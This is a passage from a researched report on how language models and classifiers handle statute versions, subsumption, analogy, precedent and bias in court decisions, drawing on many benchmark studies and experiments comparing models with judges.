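The largest loss was 27.2 points, for the classifier XLM-R Large. Trained on decisions from the first period, it had a macro F1 of 68.2 on that period and 41.0 on the third. But the recent cases are also harder to predict, since the same classifier scored only 59.1 on them when trained on decisions from the third period. By that comparison, about 18 of the 27 points come from outdated training and the other 9 from harder cases. Ovcharov's design cannot separate the effect of new statutes from that of a war that changed what people went to court about.

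The loss occurred mainly when classifiers trained on older decisions were tested on newer ones. The smaller version of the classifier, trained on the third period, scored 69.3 on decisions from the first. Ovcharov attributes this to new law mostly adding to old law, so that recent judgments still contain much of the earlier material. The order of retraining mattered for the same reason. When Ovcharov trained the two general-purpose classifiers on the three periods in date order, their scores rose by 16.5 to 19.0 points on the newest decisions and did not fall on the oldest. Training in reverse order lowered their scores on the newest decisions by 12.2 to 14.3 points.

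### A procedure for courts

A court can guard against most of these errors with four steps.

1. **Build a dated database.** For each article, it should hold every version with its first and last day in force, along with the transitional rules. The Thai database has 394,943 dated texts for 106,041 sections. In China, it also needs the judicial interpretations, since the sums for theft went up in 2013 without any change to Article 264. Staff should take the wording from official publications. According to Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, earlier research found that models which had to merge an amendment into a statute got the text exactly right only half of the time, and 21% of the time for a chain of amendments. Even a complete database will not show when courts change their reading of an article whose text stays the same.

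2. **Extract the dates.** The software should list the dates in the file together with what happened on each, and the judge should confirm which event is decisive. This has to happen separately for each legal issue, because one contract can fall under two laws. If the judge cannot tell whether the tenant's email arrived in December or January, the version itself depends on a disputed fact.

3. **Compare the versions.** If the article has not changed between the decisive event and the judgment, there is nothing to compare. If it has, the software should show the wordings side by side with the transitional rule. In a criminal case, it should show every version from the act to the judgment and the result under each. It should not hide small edits, since a single changed cross-reference can reverse a case.

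A second model can check the citations, but only if it compares the texts itself. Shah and colleagues asked models to spot answers that cited outdated internet standards, with and without a record of replacements that was missing some entries. On 24 outdated citations that the record wrongly showed as current, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 without the record and only one with it. GPT-5.5 caught 23 without it and nine with it. Telling the models that the record might be incomplete restored most of the detections these two had lost.

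4. **Test the software after each amendment.** Someone with legal training should write a few pairs of cases for every changed article before it takes effect. One pair should have the same facts on either side of the starting date. Another should include a case whose result changes and one whose result does not. A criminal amendment needs at least one case in which the milder law reaches back. If a classifier trained on old judgments fails, the court should switch it off for that article until there are enough new judgments to retrain it.

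## Deciding whether the facts meet the terms of the article

Even with the right article in the correct wording, the judge still has to decide whether it covers the facts. This requires matching the evidence to each element of the article, settling the meaning of any disputed word, and checking for exceptions. A model can write out all of these steps, but that does not prove that it used them to reach its answer.

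### A bicycle worth 1,800 yuan

Suppose the bicycle theft happened in China. Article 264 requires that the man took someone else's property, that he meant to keep it, and that its value was "relatively large". Burglary, pickpocketing, repeated theft and theft while carrying a weapon count whatever the value, but he did none of these. The camera footage proves that he took the bicycle. The bolt cutters and the cellar are evidence that he meant to keep it. A receipt shows a price of 1,800 yuan.

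The case now depends on what amount counts as "relatively large". A 2013 judicial interpretation allowed each province to set the lower limit between 1,000 and 3,000 yuan. If the province chose 2,000, the bicycle is worth too little and the man has not committed the offence, though the police can still fine or briefly detain him.

The same interpretation allows a court to halve the limit in certain situations, such as when the thief has an earlier conviction for theft or the victim is disabled. If the man has such a conviction, the limit can drop to 1,000 yuan, and he would then be guilty. A program that stopped after comparing 1,800 with 2,000 would get the arithmetic right, and its draft would look complete. The only sign of the error would be that the draft doesn't mention his record.

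Even this case requires some judgment. The court can choose whether to halve the limit. The receipt counts unless its figure is clearly unreasonable, which it might be if the bicycle is ten years old.

Once the elements are met, criminal courts in many civil-law countries also ask whether something justified the act and whether the defendant was to blame for it. A man who takes a bicycle to fetch help for an injured stranger may meet every element of unauthorised use and still have committed no crime. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Guilt* that legal models of the time did not reason through these stages and so attached a charge to every case they received. The team built a dataset that includes innocent defendants to correct this.

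### Making a model follow the steps

The simplest way to imitate subsumption is to prompt the model to list the elements, quote the evidence for each, mark each one as met, unmet or unclear, and then look for exceptions. Multi-agent systems divide the work among models that play different courtroom roles. *LegalWorld* (2026), a simulated Chinese court, instructs its judge to steer the debate through the disputed issues, the facts, liability and the applicable law. On appeal, its judge examines whether the first court found the facts and applied the law correctly.

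The disputed issues come first because they need the most attention. In the bicycle case, nobody doubts that a bicycle is movable, so a model doesn't need to spend a page on that point. The parties disagree about what the man intended, so the model should focus on the evidence of his intent. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in a system that breaks a case into its disputed points, then checks and corrects each step of the reasoning.

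The danger is that every later step depends on finding the right issue. In Chen and colleagues' tests on traffic accident cases without statute text, Gemini 3 Pro most often first failed at identifying the disputed issues. Qwen3-Instruct first failed there in 23% of cases and at picking out the relevant facts in 37%. Both models followed the same steps in the same order, so the test cannot show whether naming the issue first improves the ruling. A court could find out by running the models on the same closed files with and without that step.

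A tidy list of elements is also weak evidence of how the model reached its result. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, the legal scholar Eric Posner said it was unclear whether the reasons models give determine their decisions. One can test this without looking inside the model. If a draft lists the bicycle hidden in the man's cellar as a reason for guilt, someone can delete that fact from the file and run the model again. If the verdict and the confidence stay the same, the fact probably did not affect the result.

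### Where the wording stops

German theft rules also leave a gap, because the code sets no sum for the "minor value" that rules out the higher penalty range. Some German courts have drawn the line at about €25 and others at €50, so if the bicycle is an old one worth €40, the thief faces the higher range in some courts but not in others.

A judge choosing a limit can consider the purpose of the exception, which is to keep petty thefts out of the harsher sentencing range. That purpose favours raising the limit as prices rise. Other articles help a little, because section 248a uses the same expression and it would be odd to give it two meanings. Legal scholars collect the competing figures and argue about them in commentaries. None of this produces a single correct number, so a model that outputs only "€50" hides a choice that the defendant's lawyer would want to contest.

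Some terms leave far more to the judge's interpretation. Section 906 of the Czech Civil Code requires judges to decide who cares for children after a divorce according to the child's best interest. If one parent moves the children to Prague, three hours away, and enrols them in a new school without asking the other, that standard does not settle how the judge should decide.

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, set out what Czech courts use to fill the gap. The Constitutional Court treats shared care as the default if four conditions hold:

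- the child and the person seeking custody have a biological tie
- the arrangement preserves the child's identity and family bonds
- that person can meet the child's physical, emotional, educational and other needs
- the court has taken the child's wishes into account.

The move to Prague does not affect the first condition. It counts against the second because it takes the children away from their other parent, their school and perhaps their grandparents. Under the third condition, the parent can still feed and house them but has shown little regard for their emotional needs. To assess the fourth, the judge has to hear the children.

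Since January 2026, Czech judges have also had to state how the parents divide the time. Case law and scholarly commentary agree that the shares need not be equal, but no rule determines whether the four conditions call for 60:40 or 70:30. A model can usefully check the conditions and point out which ones the file does not address. Any ratio it gives, however precise it looks, rests on a judgment about how much a broken bond matters compared with a good school.

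Pruss and Allen (2025) make this argument about legal words generally in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, a response to American judges and scholars who propose asking models for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. If a sign forbids vehicles in the park, one proposed method asks a model what share of the public would call a pushchair a vehicle. Another scores how close "pushchair" and "vehicle" are in meaning, as a statute search does. Results from both methods correlated with a survey of 2,800 people. Pruss and Allen accept that models might one day match public opinion closely, but hold that applying the term is still a value judgment, which a judge cannot get from a survey.

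### The ban on analogy

Criminal law limits how far a judge may fill gaps in a statute. Suppose the man in Germany had taken a rowing boat instead of a bicycle, used it for an hour and brought it back. He never meant to keep it, so this is not theft. Section 248b punishes the unauthorised use of motor vehicles and bicycles, and a rowing boat is neither. The court has to acquit him, even if the judge thinks taking the boat was as bad as taking a bicycle.

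The German constitution allows punishment only if a law defined the offence before the act. Courts may therefore interpret a word within its possible meaning, but they may not extend an article to similar conduct outside that meaning if this harms the accused. In 1899 Germany's supreme court at the time refused to treat tapping electricity as theft because electricity was not a "thing". Parliament passed a special law against it the following year. Other codes have similar rules. China's 1979 Criminal Law let courts convict by analogy if the Supreme People's Court approved, but the 1997 revision abolished this.

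Criminal courts may use analogy in favour of the accused, and private-law courts use it routinely. For example, a court may apply a rule on sales to a similar contract that the code does not cover. Reasoning by analogy can therefore work well for a model in a contract dispute, but using it against the accused in a criminal trial could lead to an unlawful conviction.

Models tend to make this mistake because they rely on patterns in past texts, and most judgments that describe someone taking a vehicle without permission end by citing an article and imposing a penalty. The rowing boat resembles the bicycle because both carry people and run on muscle power. A similarity score falls gradually from racing bicycles to rowing boats, but a court has to draw a line between them.

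It is hard to say how often current models cross that line, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's weak results on unpunishable conduct in Lu and colleagues' test suggest that the problem is real.

Human judges also cross the line between interpreting a statute and extending it by analogy. In 1957 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of thieves who had used a motor vehicle to steal wood from a forest. The law set a higher penalty for using a harnessed cart, and the court applied that penalty, reasoning that the purpose was the same. Many German scholars regard this as a forbidden analogy.

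Two easy precautions are to let the program answer that no article applies and to make it quote, for every element, the statutory words that cover the fact. In the rowing boat case, it would have to quote "bicycle" as the word that covers a boat, and any judge would notice the mistake.

### GPT-4o and a war crimes appeal

Formalism means deciding by the wording of the rule alone, without weighing fairness in the particular case. Researchers have compared the formalism of models and judges by giving both the same case and changing one detail at a time.

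Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. The defendant was a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The appeal depended on whether the offence required the aid to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. In half of the versions, an earlier decision held that it did, which pointed to acquittal, and in the other half an earlier decision held that it did not. The defendant was either remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal.

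GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It had the full statute and both sides' briefs, but only summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the full texts were too long for it. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while only 40% of the judges did. Overall, the judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unrepentant. GPT-4o was 6 points less likely to do so, a difference that could have been due to chance.

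The students also largely ignored the defendant's character, so Posner and Saran call the model a formalist like them. The label fits how GPT-4o treated character better than how it treated precedent. When the precedent pointed to acquittal, GPT-4o still upheld about three quarters of the convictions, compared with nearly all of them when the precedent supported conviction. Posner and Saran suspect that it generally tends to uphold lower courts. The precedents were not binding, so departing from them was not necessarily an error.

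Attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges failed. When told that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, GPT-4o mentioned the man's reconciliation work but dismissed it. The new prompt also removed the effect of precedent, which a court would want to survive a small change of instructions. When asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, GPT-4o answered 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth.

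One explanation is that models learn from the reasons judges write, which can leave out what influenced their decisions. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, though it evidently affected them.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

A war crimes appeal is not typical of a judge's work, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, also repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided a dispute about a car accident. The injured passenger had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and scarring. Nebraska law would award her the full amount, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. The judges only had to choose which state's law applied.

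In half of the versions the court sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selects the state where the accident happened. In the other half it sat in South Dakota, which uses an open-ended standard that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to mean the state where both people lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They also varied which party deserved more sympathy. GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times, with the full text of every case and statute the parties cited. The table shows how often each decision-maker reached the result the designers considered correct.

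| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges did not favour the sympathetic party this time, but they seem to have disliked the cap. If they had all followed the law, 46% would have applied it, but only 31% did. They also avoided it more under South Dakota's flexible standard than under Wyoming's rule. In one South Dakota version, where the law pointed to the cap and the injured woman was the sympathetic party, only 18% applied it. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so some may have misread where the woman lived.

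Posner and Saran doubt that all of these decisions were mistakes. One judge sitting in South Dakota chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and thought the shared home state trivial by comparison. The standard arguably allows that. If so, GPT-5's score of 100 out of 100 in the South Dakota half measures agreement with one reasonable reading of an open-ended term. A court that relied on it would get uniform answers to a question on which competent lawyers differ, and the output would not reveal the disagreement.

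### Law and justice in 50,000 decisions

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash handle conflicts between rules and fairness. Six experiments with short written scenarios, comprising about 50,000 decisions, compared the models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the two considerations, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents changed little. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would do, but remained far more rigid than people.

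Applying these results to courts that work from a code is an inference, because the judges in both of Posner and Saran's comparisons were American and the cases depended on an international tribunal's precedents and on American choice-of-law doctrine. Judges who trained under a code might follow the rule more often than 52% of the time. The models are the same everywhere, so their results probably apply to these courts better than the judges' results do.

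There are good reasons to read statutes strictly. A legislature that caps damages has made a choice, and a judge who uses a flexible standard to avoid the cap overrides that choice. The next victim, whose judge applies the cap, gets a third of the money. In criminal law, strict reading protects the accused, such as the man with the rowing boat.

The opposing argument is that judges' resistance corrects bad rules, since judges who followed every rule perfectly would give no sign that something was wrong. The 61 judges took part in 2017 and 2018, when the Kansas cap was still law. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck it down, and Posner and Saran count fourteen state supreme courts that have rejected such caps.

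Under a code, the second argument has a firmer legal basis, because legislatures wrote fairness into the articles. The German Civil Code requires people to perform their obligations in good faith, and section 313 lets a court adjust a contract when circumstances have changed so much that holding a party to it would be unreasonable. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people in contract experiments sometimes waived their rights or shared a loss when the other side faced real hardship, while GPT-4o almost never shared losses and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right. Those experiments were about how contracting parties behave, but a model that decided cases with the same leaning would misapply section 313.

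A prompt that tells a model to "apply the law strictly" suits the 2,000-yuan limit but is wrong for hardship. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the wording of that instruction may matter more than the facts, so courts have good reason to write a separate instruction for each article and publish them.

### Changing a name

Harašta and colleagues tested whether a parent's gender changes a model's answer on shared care. They wrote a Czech divorce case in two versions, one calling the parents Adam and Eve and the other calling them Parent1 and Parent2. In each run, one parent had one of nine problems, such as heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent, or moving the children to Prague without consent. They ran each combination 20 times on each model. They told the models to apply Czech law but did not supply its text. The table shows the average percentage of the children's time that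 each model gave to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31 | 35 | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 49 | 32 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38 | 41 | 39 | 42 |

The comparison between Adam and Eve exaggerates the effect of gender because Eve, like Parent2, also took the parental leave and earns less. Llama 3.3 gave Eve 3 points more than Adam, but it also gave 3 points more to Parent2 than to Parent1, so the names made no difference on average. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was about 18 points with names and 3 without, so the names account for about 15 points. For the other two models, they account for about 5.

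Some of the detailed results are so strange that they need another explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave Eve 68% of the time with the children after she had been violent towards Adam, but gave Parent2 30% in the same position. When the parent had controlled the children's contacts, the figures were 60% and 38%. Each pair adds up to nearly 100%, so the model may sometimes have reported the other parent's share. Harašta and colleagues mostly did not keep the full answers, so this is hard to check. They describe their results as preliminary and ran no significance tests. All four models are small or older.

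If the leaning is real, it may come partly from court practice. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A forecast for a divorcing father should take the 2024 rate into account, but a recommendation to the judge should not, because the law is neutral between the parents.

### Changing the wording

A model can also give different answers to the same case. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in a set of invented disputes. Even when set to give the most predictable answer possible, some models contradicted themselves on identical questions in up to half of the cases. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025) calls experiments that use models to interpret legal texts "brittle and arbitrary". Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace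 judges* describes a student's experiments on whether models can stand in for an ordinary reader. Based on the results, she argues that models are less stable than many people assume.

Newer evidence, by contrast, suggests that models are consistent, at least on clear questions. GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, and gave it again when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and should consider sympathy. Katz and Zamir found that their three models varied far less than people did. The older and newer findings could both be right if models are consistent when the materials support one answer and inconsistent when they don't, but this still needs testing on the best models of late 2026.

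To make use of this instability, a court can have the software run a case several times before the judge sees a proposed subsumption, with the parties' names swapped, the evidence reordered and the facts reworded. If the answer changes, the runs will usually differ on one element, and the judge should decide that element without the draft.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence that the answer is right. GPT-4.1 scored 50% in the car accident case because it got every South Dakota run right and every Wyoming run wrong. Posner and Saran think it may have always applied the law of the shared home state, whatever the governing rule. Twenty-five more Wyoming runs would have produced the same wrong answer, so the judge still needs to see the text of the rule.

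## Using earlier judgments beside the code, and how precedent-based systems differ

The text of a rule is enough when the rule is a damages cap of $250,000, but many articles are less complete. Section 316 of the German Criminal Code punishes people who drive when alcohol has made them unfit to drive safely, but it gives no blood-alcohol limit. The Federal Court of Justice has set the limit by case law. Since 1990 it has treated any motorist with at least 1.1 parts of alcohol per thousand of blood as unfit, however well they drove. Before that the figure was 1.3. A driver with 1.2 could avoid conviction in 1989 if nothing else pointed to unfitness, but not in 1991, although the wording of the section was the same.

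### How past judgments get into the answer

A program given only the code would probably still convict this driver, because it has learned from judgments. A classifier like those built on CAIL2018 learns only from decided cases, so it reproduces the practice of the courts. A large language model is trained on the code as well as on judgments, textbooks and news reports that repeat the 1.1 figure. Its draft might cite section 316 correctly and reach the right result, but it would give no source for the figure that decides the case.

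A defence lawyer cannot easily challenge a figure of unknown origin. If the Federal Court of Justice lowered the limit to 1.0 next month, the model would keep using 1.1, and an automatic citation check would not detect the error.

Most open-ended terms depend on earlier judgments in the same way, though few are defined by a number. The "child's best interest" in the Czech Civil Code means, in practice, the four conditions that the Constitutional Court has set for shared care. Leaving past judgments out of a court's database does not remove them from a model's training. If the software searches past judgments openly, the judge can at least see which decisions support an answer. The screen should also show each decision's rank, so that a Chinese judge can tell a guiding case from an ordinary judgment.

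### The same tasks under precedent

| Task | Code as primary authority | Precedent as primary authority |
|---|---|---|
| What to find | The article that covers the facts, and any special rule that displaces it | The judgments that bind the court, and the passage in each that decided the point |
| Checking a citation | Look up the number and compare the wording | Find the judgment, read what it decided, and check how later courts have treated it |
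| How law goes out of date | The legislature amends or repeals the article from a set date | A later court overrules the judgment, or courts narrow it case by case |
| An invented authority | A number that does not exist, or a real number with the wrong content | A case that does not exist, or a real case with a made-up quotation or ruling |
| Typical outcome label | Article, charge, prison term, or how much of a claim the court granted | Often, whether an appeal court upheld the ruling below |

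A code article is usually a few lines long, and all of it is law. In a judgment, only the reasoning needed for the result binds later courts, and it can be hard to locate. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected US Supreme Court decisions with a median length of 17,607 words. The files include dissents, so a passage that clearly states a rule may come from judges who were outvoted.

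Article numbers run in sequence up to a known last one, which gives a rough check on whether a cited article exists, but case names have no such order. In 2023, lawyers in New York relied on "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a case that ChatGPT had made up. The volume and page number in the citation belonged to a real judgment about something else.

Even when a cited case is real, lawyers must check that it is still "good law". *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tasks for language models, therefore includes recognising sentences that overrule an earlier decision. Overruling is the clearest way for a precedent to lose its force, but a later court may instead distinguish the case by holding that its facts differ in some important way. If enough courts do this, the precedent applies to very few disputes, and there is no date on which it stopped being law.

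The outcome labels can also mislead anyone who compares scores. *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) labels 471 American negligence appeals "affirm", "reverse" or "mixed". "Affirm" means that the appeal court left the ruling below in place, so in a patient's case against a surgeon it favours whichever of them won at trial. The difference comes partly from the level of the court, since German appeal courts also uphold and overturn rulings.

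Sesodia and colleagues also tested whether precedents help with prediction. They first gave GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro the facts and history of each case. Adding the passages of the judgment that set out the relevant precedents barely improved the models' scores. When asked to summarise cases from their citations, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could seldom give any information beyond the citation itself. A search tool that returned only case names would therefore have been of little use to them.

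### Similar cases in Chinese criminal trials

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, measured what past cases add to predictions under a code. Their system, now of historical interest, works in four steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, condenses the facts into the defendant's motive, the conduct, and what happened afterwards, such as a surrender to the police.
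2. A small classifier proposes three candidate answers, for example three article numbers.
3. For each candidate, a search through 4,000 earlier cases fetches the most similar one that ended with that answer.
4. The language model compares the new case with the three old ones and chooses.

In one case, a defendant rented cars and then sold them. Two older programs predicted contract fraud, probably because the facts mentioned a contract. Wu and colleagues' system compared the case with precedents and correctly predicted ordinary fraud, since the contract was only a means to the crime.

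The table shows accuracy in percent with and without the past cases. The newer cases are more recent than the language model's training data. In both sets, the facts come from finished judgments.

| Prediction | CAIL2018, without | CAIL2018, with | Newer cases, without | Newer cases, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 85.0 | 87.1 | 54.7 | 94.2 |
| Charge | 85.0 | 95.0 | 83.5 | 94.2 |
| Prison term | 32.3 | 48.7 | 35.8 | 43.5 |

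The rise from 54.7% to 94.2% probably overstates the value of precedent, because the small classifier alone got 82.6% of the articles right in the newer cases. Without past cases, the language model had only article numbers to choose from, and it made the classifier's answers worse. Each past case showed it what one of the numbers stood for. The text of the articles might have done the same, but the experiment did not include it.

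The gains for prison terms are better evidence, because the articles set a range but don't fix where in it a sentence should fall. Similar cases added 8 to 16 points, but the system was still wrong more than half of the time, even though it only had to pick one of ten bands of sentence length.

### When the courts change their reading

South Korea punishes people who refuse military service without "justifiable grounds". Its courts convicted conscientious objectors for decades. In November 2018, the full bench of the Supreme Court held that sincere conscientious objection can be such a ground, although the phrase in the statute had not changed.

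*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested how models handle changes of this kind in Korean law. In one task, the model received a summary of a judgment and a description of how the law later changed, and had to choose the dates of the act and the trial that would lead to a similar result. Of the 100 questions, 48 concerned a change of precedent, 44 a Constitutional Court ruling against a provision, and only eight an amendment. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 got 77% right when the new rule governed and 49% when the old one did. At its lowest setting, it got only 5% right when the old rule governed. Models had the same trouble with China's replaced statutes.

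Changes in case law also apply to past conduct differently from changes in statutes. Germany's milder-law rule covers changes in legislation. The Federal Constitutional Court has held that the ban on retroactive punishment does not stop courts from applying a lower alcohol limit set by case law to earlier journeys. A program that applied the milder-law rule to case law would therefore predict acquittals for drivers whom a German court would convict.

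In another task, models had to say why judgments on the same issue had shifted. The options were new social convictions, a new statutory text, a new reading by the courts, or new circumstances such as technology. At the low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash recognised about 90% of the changes in statutory text but only 45% of the new readings. GPT-5 recognised 71% and 54%, respectively. Guessing would give 25%. Confusing these causes matters in practice because lower courts are expected to follow a new reading from the full bench but are not bound by a shift in public opinion.

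Jung and colleagues suggest that models may handle common-law patterns of change better because so much of their training data is in English. This explanation is speculative, and the models did not all show the same tendency. The test is also small, with 26 questions on new readings, partly because clear reversals are rare. The Korean Supreme Court's full bench issued only 498 decisions in the 30 years to 2023.

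### A treaty court with its own case law

The European Court of Human Rights combines features of both traditions. It applies a written treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, but the treaty's broad terms get most of their meaning from the court's own judgments. Article 11 protects peaceful assembly and allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society". Those words alone are not enough to predict whether the police may clear a particular sit-in.

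Engel and colleagues used this court to test which kind of legal material helps a model most. Six models, one of them at two settings, predicted whether there had been a violation in 13 assembly cases. They worked from summaries that the court's staff had written before the decisions, so the facts were not slanted towards the result. Each model worked under six conditions:

- the facts alone
- the facts and an outline of the legal test, from whether Article 11 applies to whether the restriction was justified
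- the facts and passages retrieved from the court's guide to its Article 11 case law
- the facts and material from a map that links each step of the test to questions and past rulings
- the facts, the passages and the map material, side by side
- the facts and a plan for the judgment, which GPT-5 had drawn up from the passages and the map.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. "All" is the average over the seven versions tested, including those not shown.

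| Material | All | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alone | 73 | 64 | 77 | 85 | 38 |
| Outline of the test | 75 | 77 | 77 | 92 | 39 |
| Passages | 80 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| Map | 87 | 87 | 92 | 85 | 69 |
| Passages and map | 90 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 69 |
| Plan | 96 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 85 |

The case law made a significant difference on average, but the outline of the test did not. This suggests that models can already follow the order of the questions without an outline, but need to be shown how the court has answered them. The written reasons also improved. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI graders gave the decisions an average of 0.64 with the facts alone and 0.78 with the plan, with the largest gains in using precedent and naming sources. From memory, the models could state general principles but rarely cite specific passages.

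The averages hide large differences between models. With the retrieved passages, GPT-4o rose from 10 correct cases to 13, while GPT-5 fell from 11 to 7. With only 13 cases, each one counts for almost eight percentage points, so a few borderline decisions can produce changes this large.

Engel and colleagues chose the cases because the court decided them after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended. But the guide dates from 2025 and might describe some of those decisions. GPT-5, which generated the plans, has newer training data that might also include them. The plans contained no predictions, but they named the decisive questions and the precedents to apply, and GPT-5 could have selected these better if its training data included the outcomes.

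The court's case law also changes over time. In *PILOT*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language classifier to predict which Convention articles the court would find violated. Its F1 was 0.80 when training and test cases came from the same years, but 0.68 when the test cases were later. Their own program also uses the outcomes of similar past cases and gives older ones less weight, so that a precedent counts for half at a set age. It reached 0.72 on the later cases. But age is a rough guide to authority, since the court still cites its *Handyside* judgment of 1976 and a ruling from five years ago may already be obsolete.

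### Overruled cases and an amended act

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can identify overruling, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. Given the full text of the later decision, the models had to name the case or cases it overruled, confirm a true statement that it had overruled a given case, and reject the same statement with the two cases swapped. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

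| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the true statement | Rejected the swapped one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71 | 75 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 6 | 63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 1 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 12 | 92 |

The perfect scores in the last column mean little, because a model could earn them by always answering "no", or by noticing that a 1987 case cannot overrule one from 1991. GPT-5 wrongly answered "no" to 55 of the true statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" to 131 of them, which is safer but hardly useful when the text contains the answer. The lowest scores are so low that a fault in the set-up, such as the required answer format, may have contributed.

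Some errors would be hard to spot. *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two cases, but one model named only one, so a lawyer who trusted the answer might go on citing the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made a more obvious error when asked what a 1914 decision had overruled. It named a 1925 case that the text never mentions.

GPT-5 named the overruled cases in 82% of decisions since 1954 but in only 35% of those before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to older legal language. The model may also have relied more on its memory of famous modern cases than on the text, and the oldest group had only 17 decisions. The dataset covers only overruling, the easier kind of change to identify, and leaves out cases that later courts narrowed.

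India combines the traditions differently, with codified contract law and binding precedent. Until 2018, its judges could choose whether to order someone to carry out a contract or only to pay damages. An amendment that year made ordering performance the normal remedy, with exceptions. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer AI services the facts of 60 disputes from established cases in early 2026, with names and dates removed. They supplied no law, though one of the services, Perplexity, could search the web for it.

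| Service | Ten cases on the new remedy | Fifty other contract cases |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 70% | 92% |
| Perplexity | 60% | 80% |
| Meta AI | 50% | 72% |

John and colleagues propose that decades of judgments under the old rule outweigh the newer statute in the training data, which they call "precedent overfitting". They acknowledge that their test cannot establish the cause. The test is also weak evidence that the amendment caused the difficulty, because each service got only one more answer right on the ten cases about damages and contract terms. In the Chinese test of replaced statutes, by contrast, models tended to prefer the newer law. Old judgments may influence models more where courts and textbooks keep quoting them, but nobody has tested this directly.

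Two of the errors show that a mixed system can get both statutes and case law wrong. Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period where the act requires at least 30 days. Meta AI treated the question of whether the amendment covers older contracts as settled, although in 2024 the Supreme Court had recalled its 2022 ruling on it. Meta AI rated its confidence in that answer 10 out of 10, and gave itself at least 9 on each of its 19 wrong answers. The prompt may have encouraged these high ratings by telling the services to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

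### Do the judges differ as much as the books?

All this assumes that judges in the two traditions work differently. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) gave 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States up to 55 minutes to decide the same international criminal appeal. A computer recorded which documents they opened. It also randomly gave each judge an earlier decision that was unfavourable, favourable or strongly favourable to the defendant.

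*Judges in the Lab* found that the judges' use of the documents and their written reasons differed from country to country, but not between common-law and civil-law countries. The earlier decision had a barely detectable effect, but it came from the same level of court and did not bind the judges as a higher court's ruling would. The result is therefore compatible with German judges following their federal courts almost without exception. The differences between countries suggest that a developer should study the judges of a particular country instead of assuming that a "civil-law judge" reads the statute first.

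In the earlier experiment with 31 American judges, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), the judges' written reasons focused on the precedent and left out the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, although law professors asked to predict the result had expected it to matter more than the defendant's character. A model trained on such reasons would learn to give precedents a weight that they did not have in the decisions.

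### Which risks come with which system

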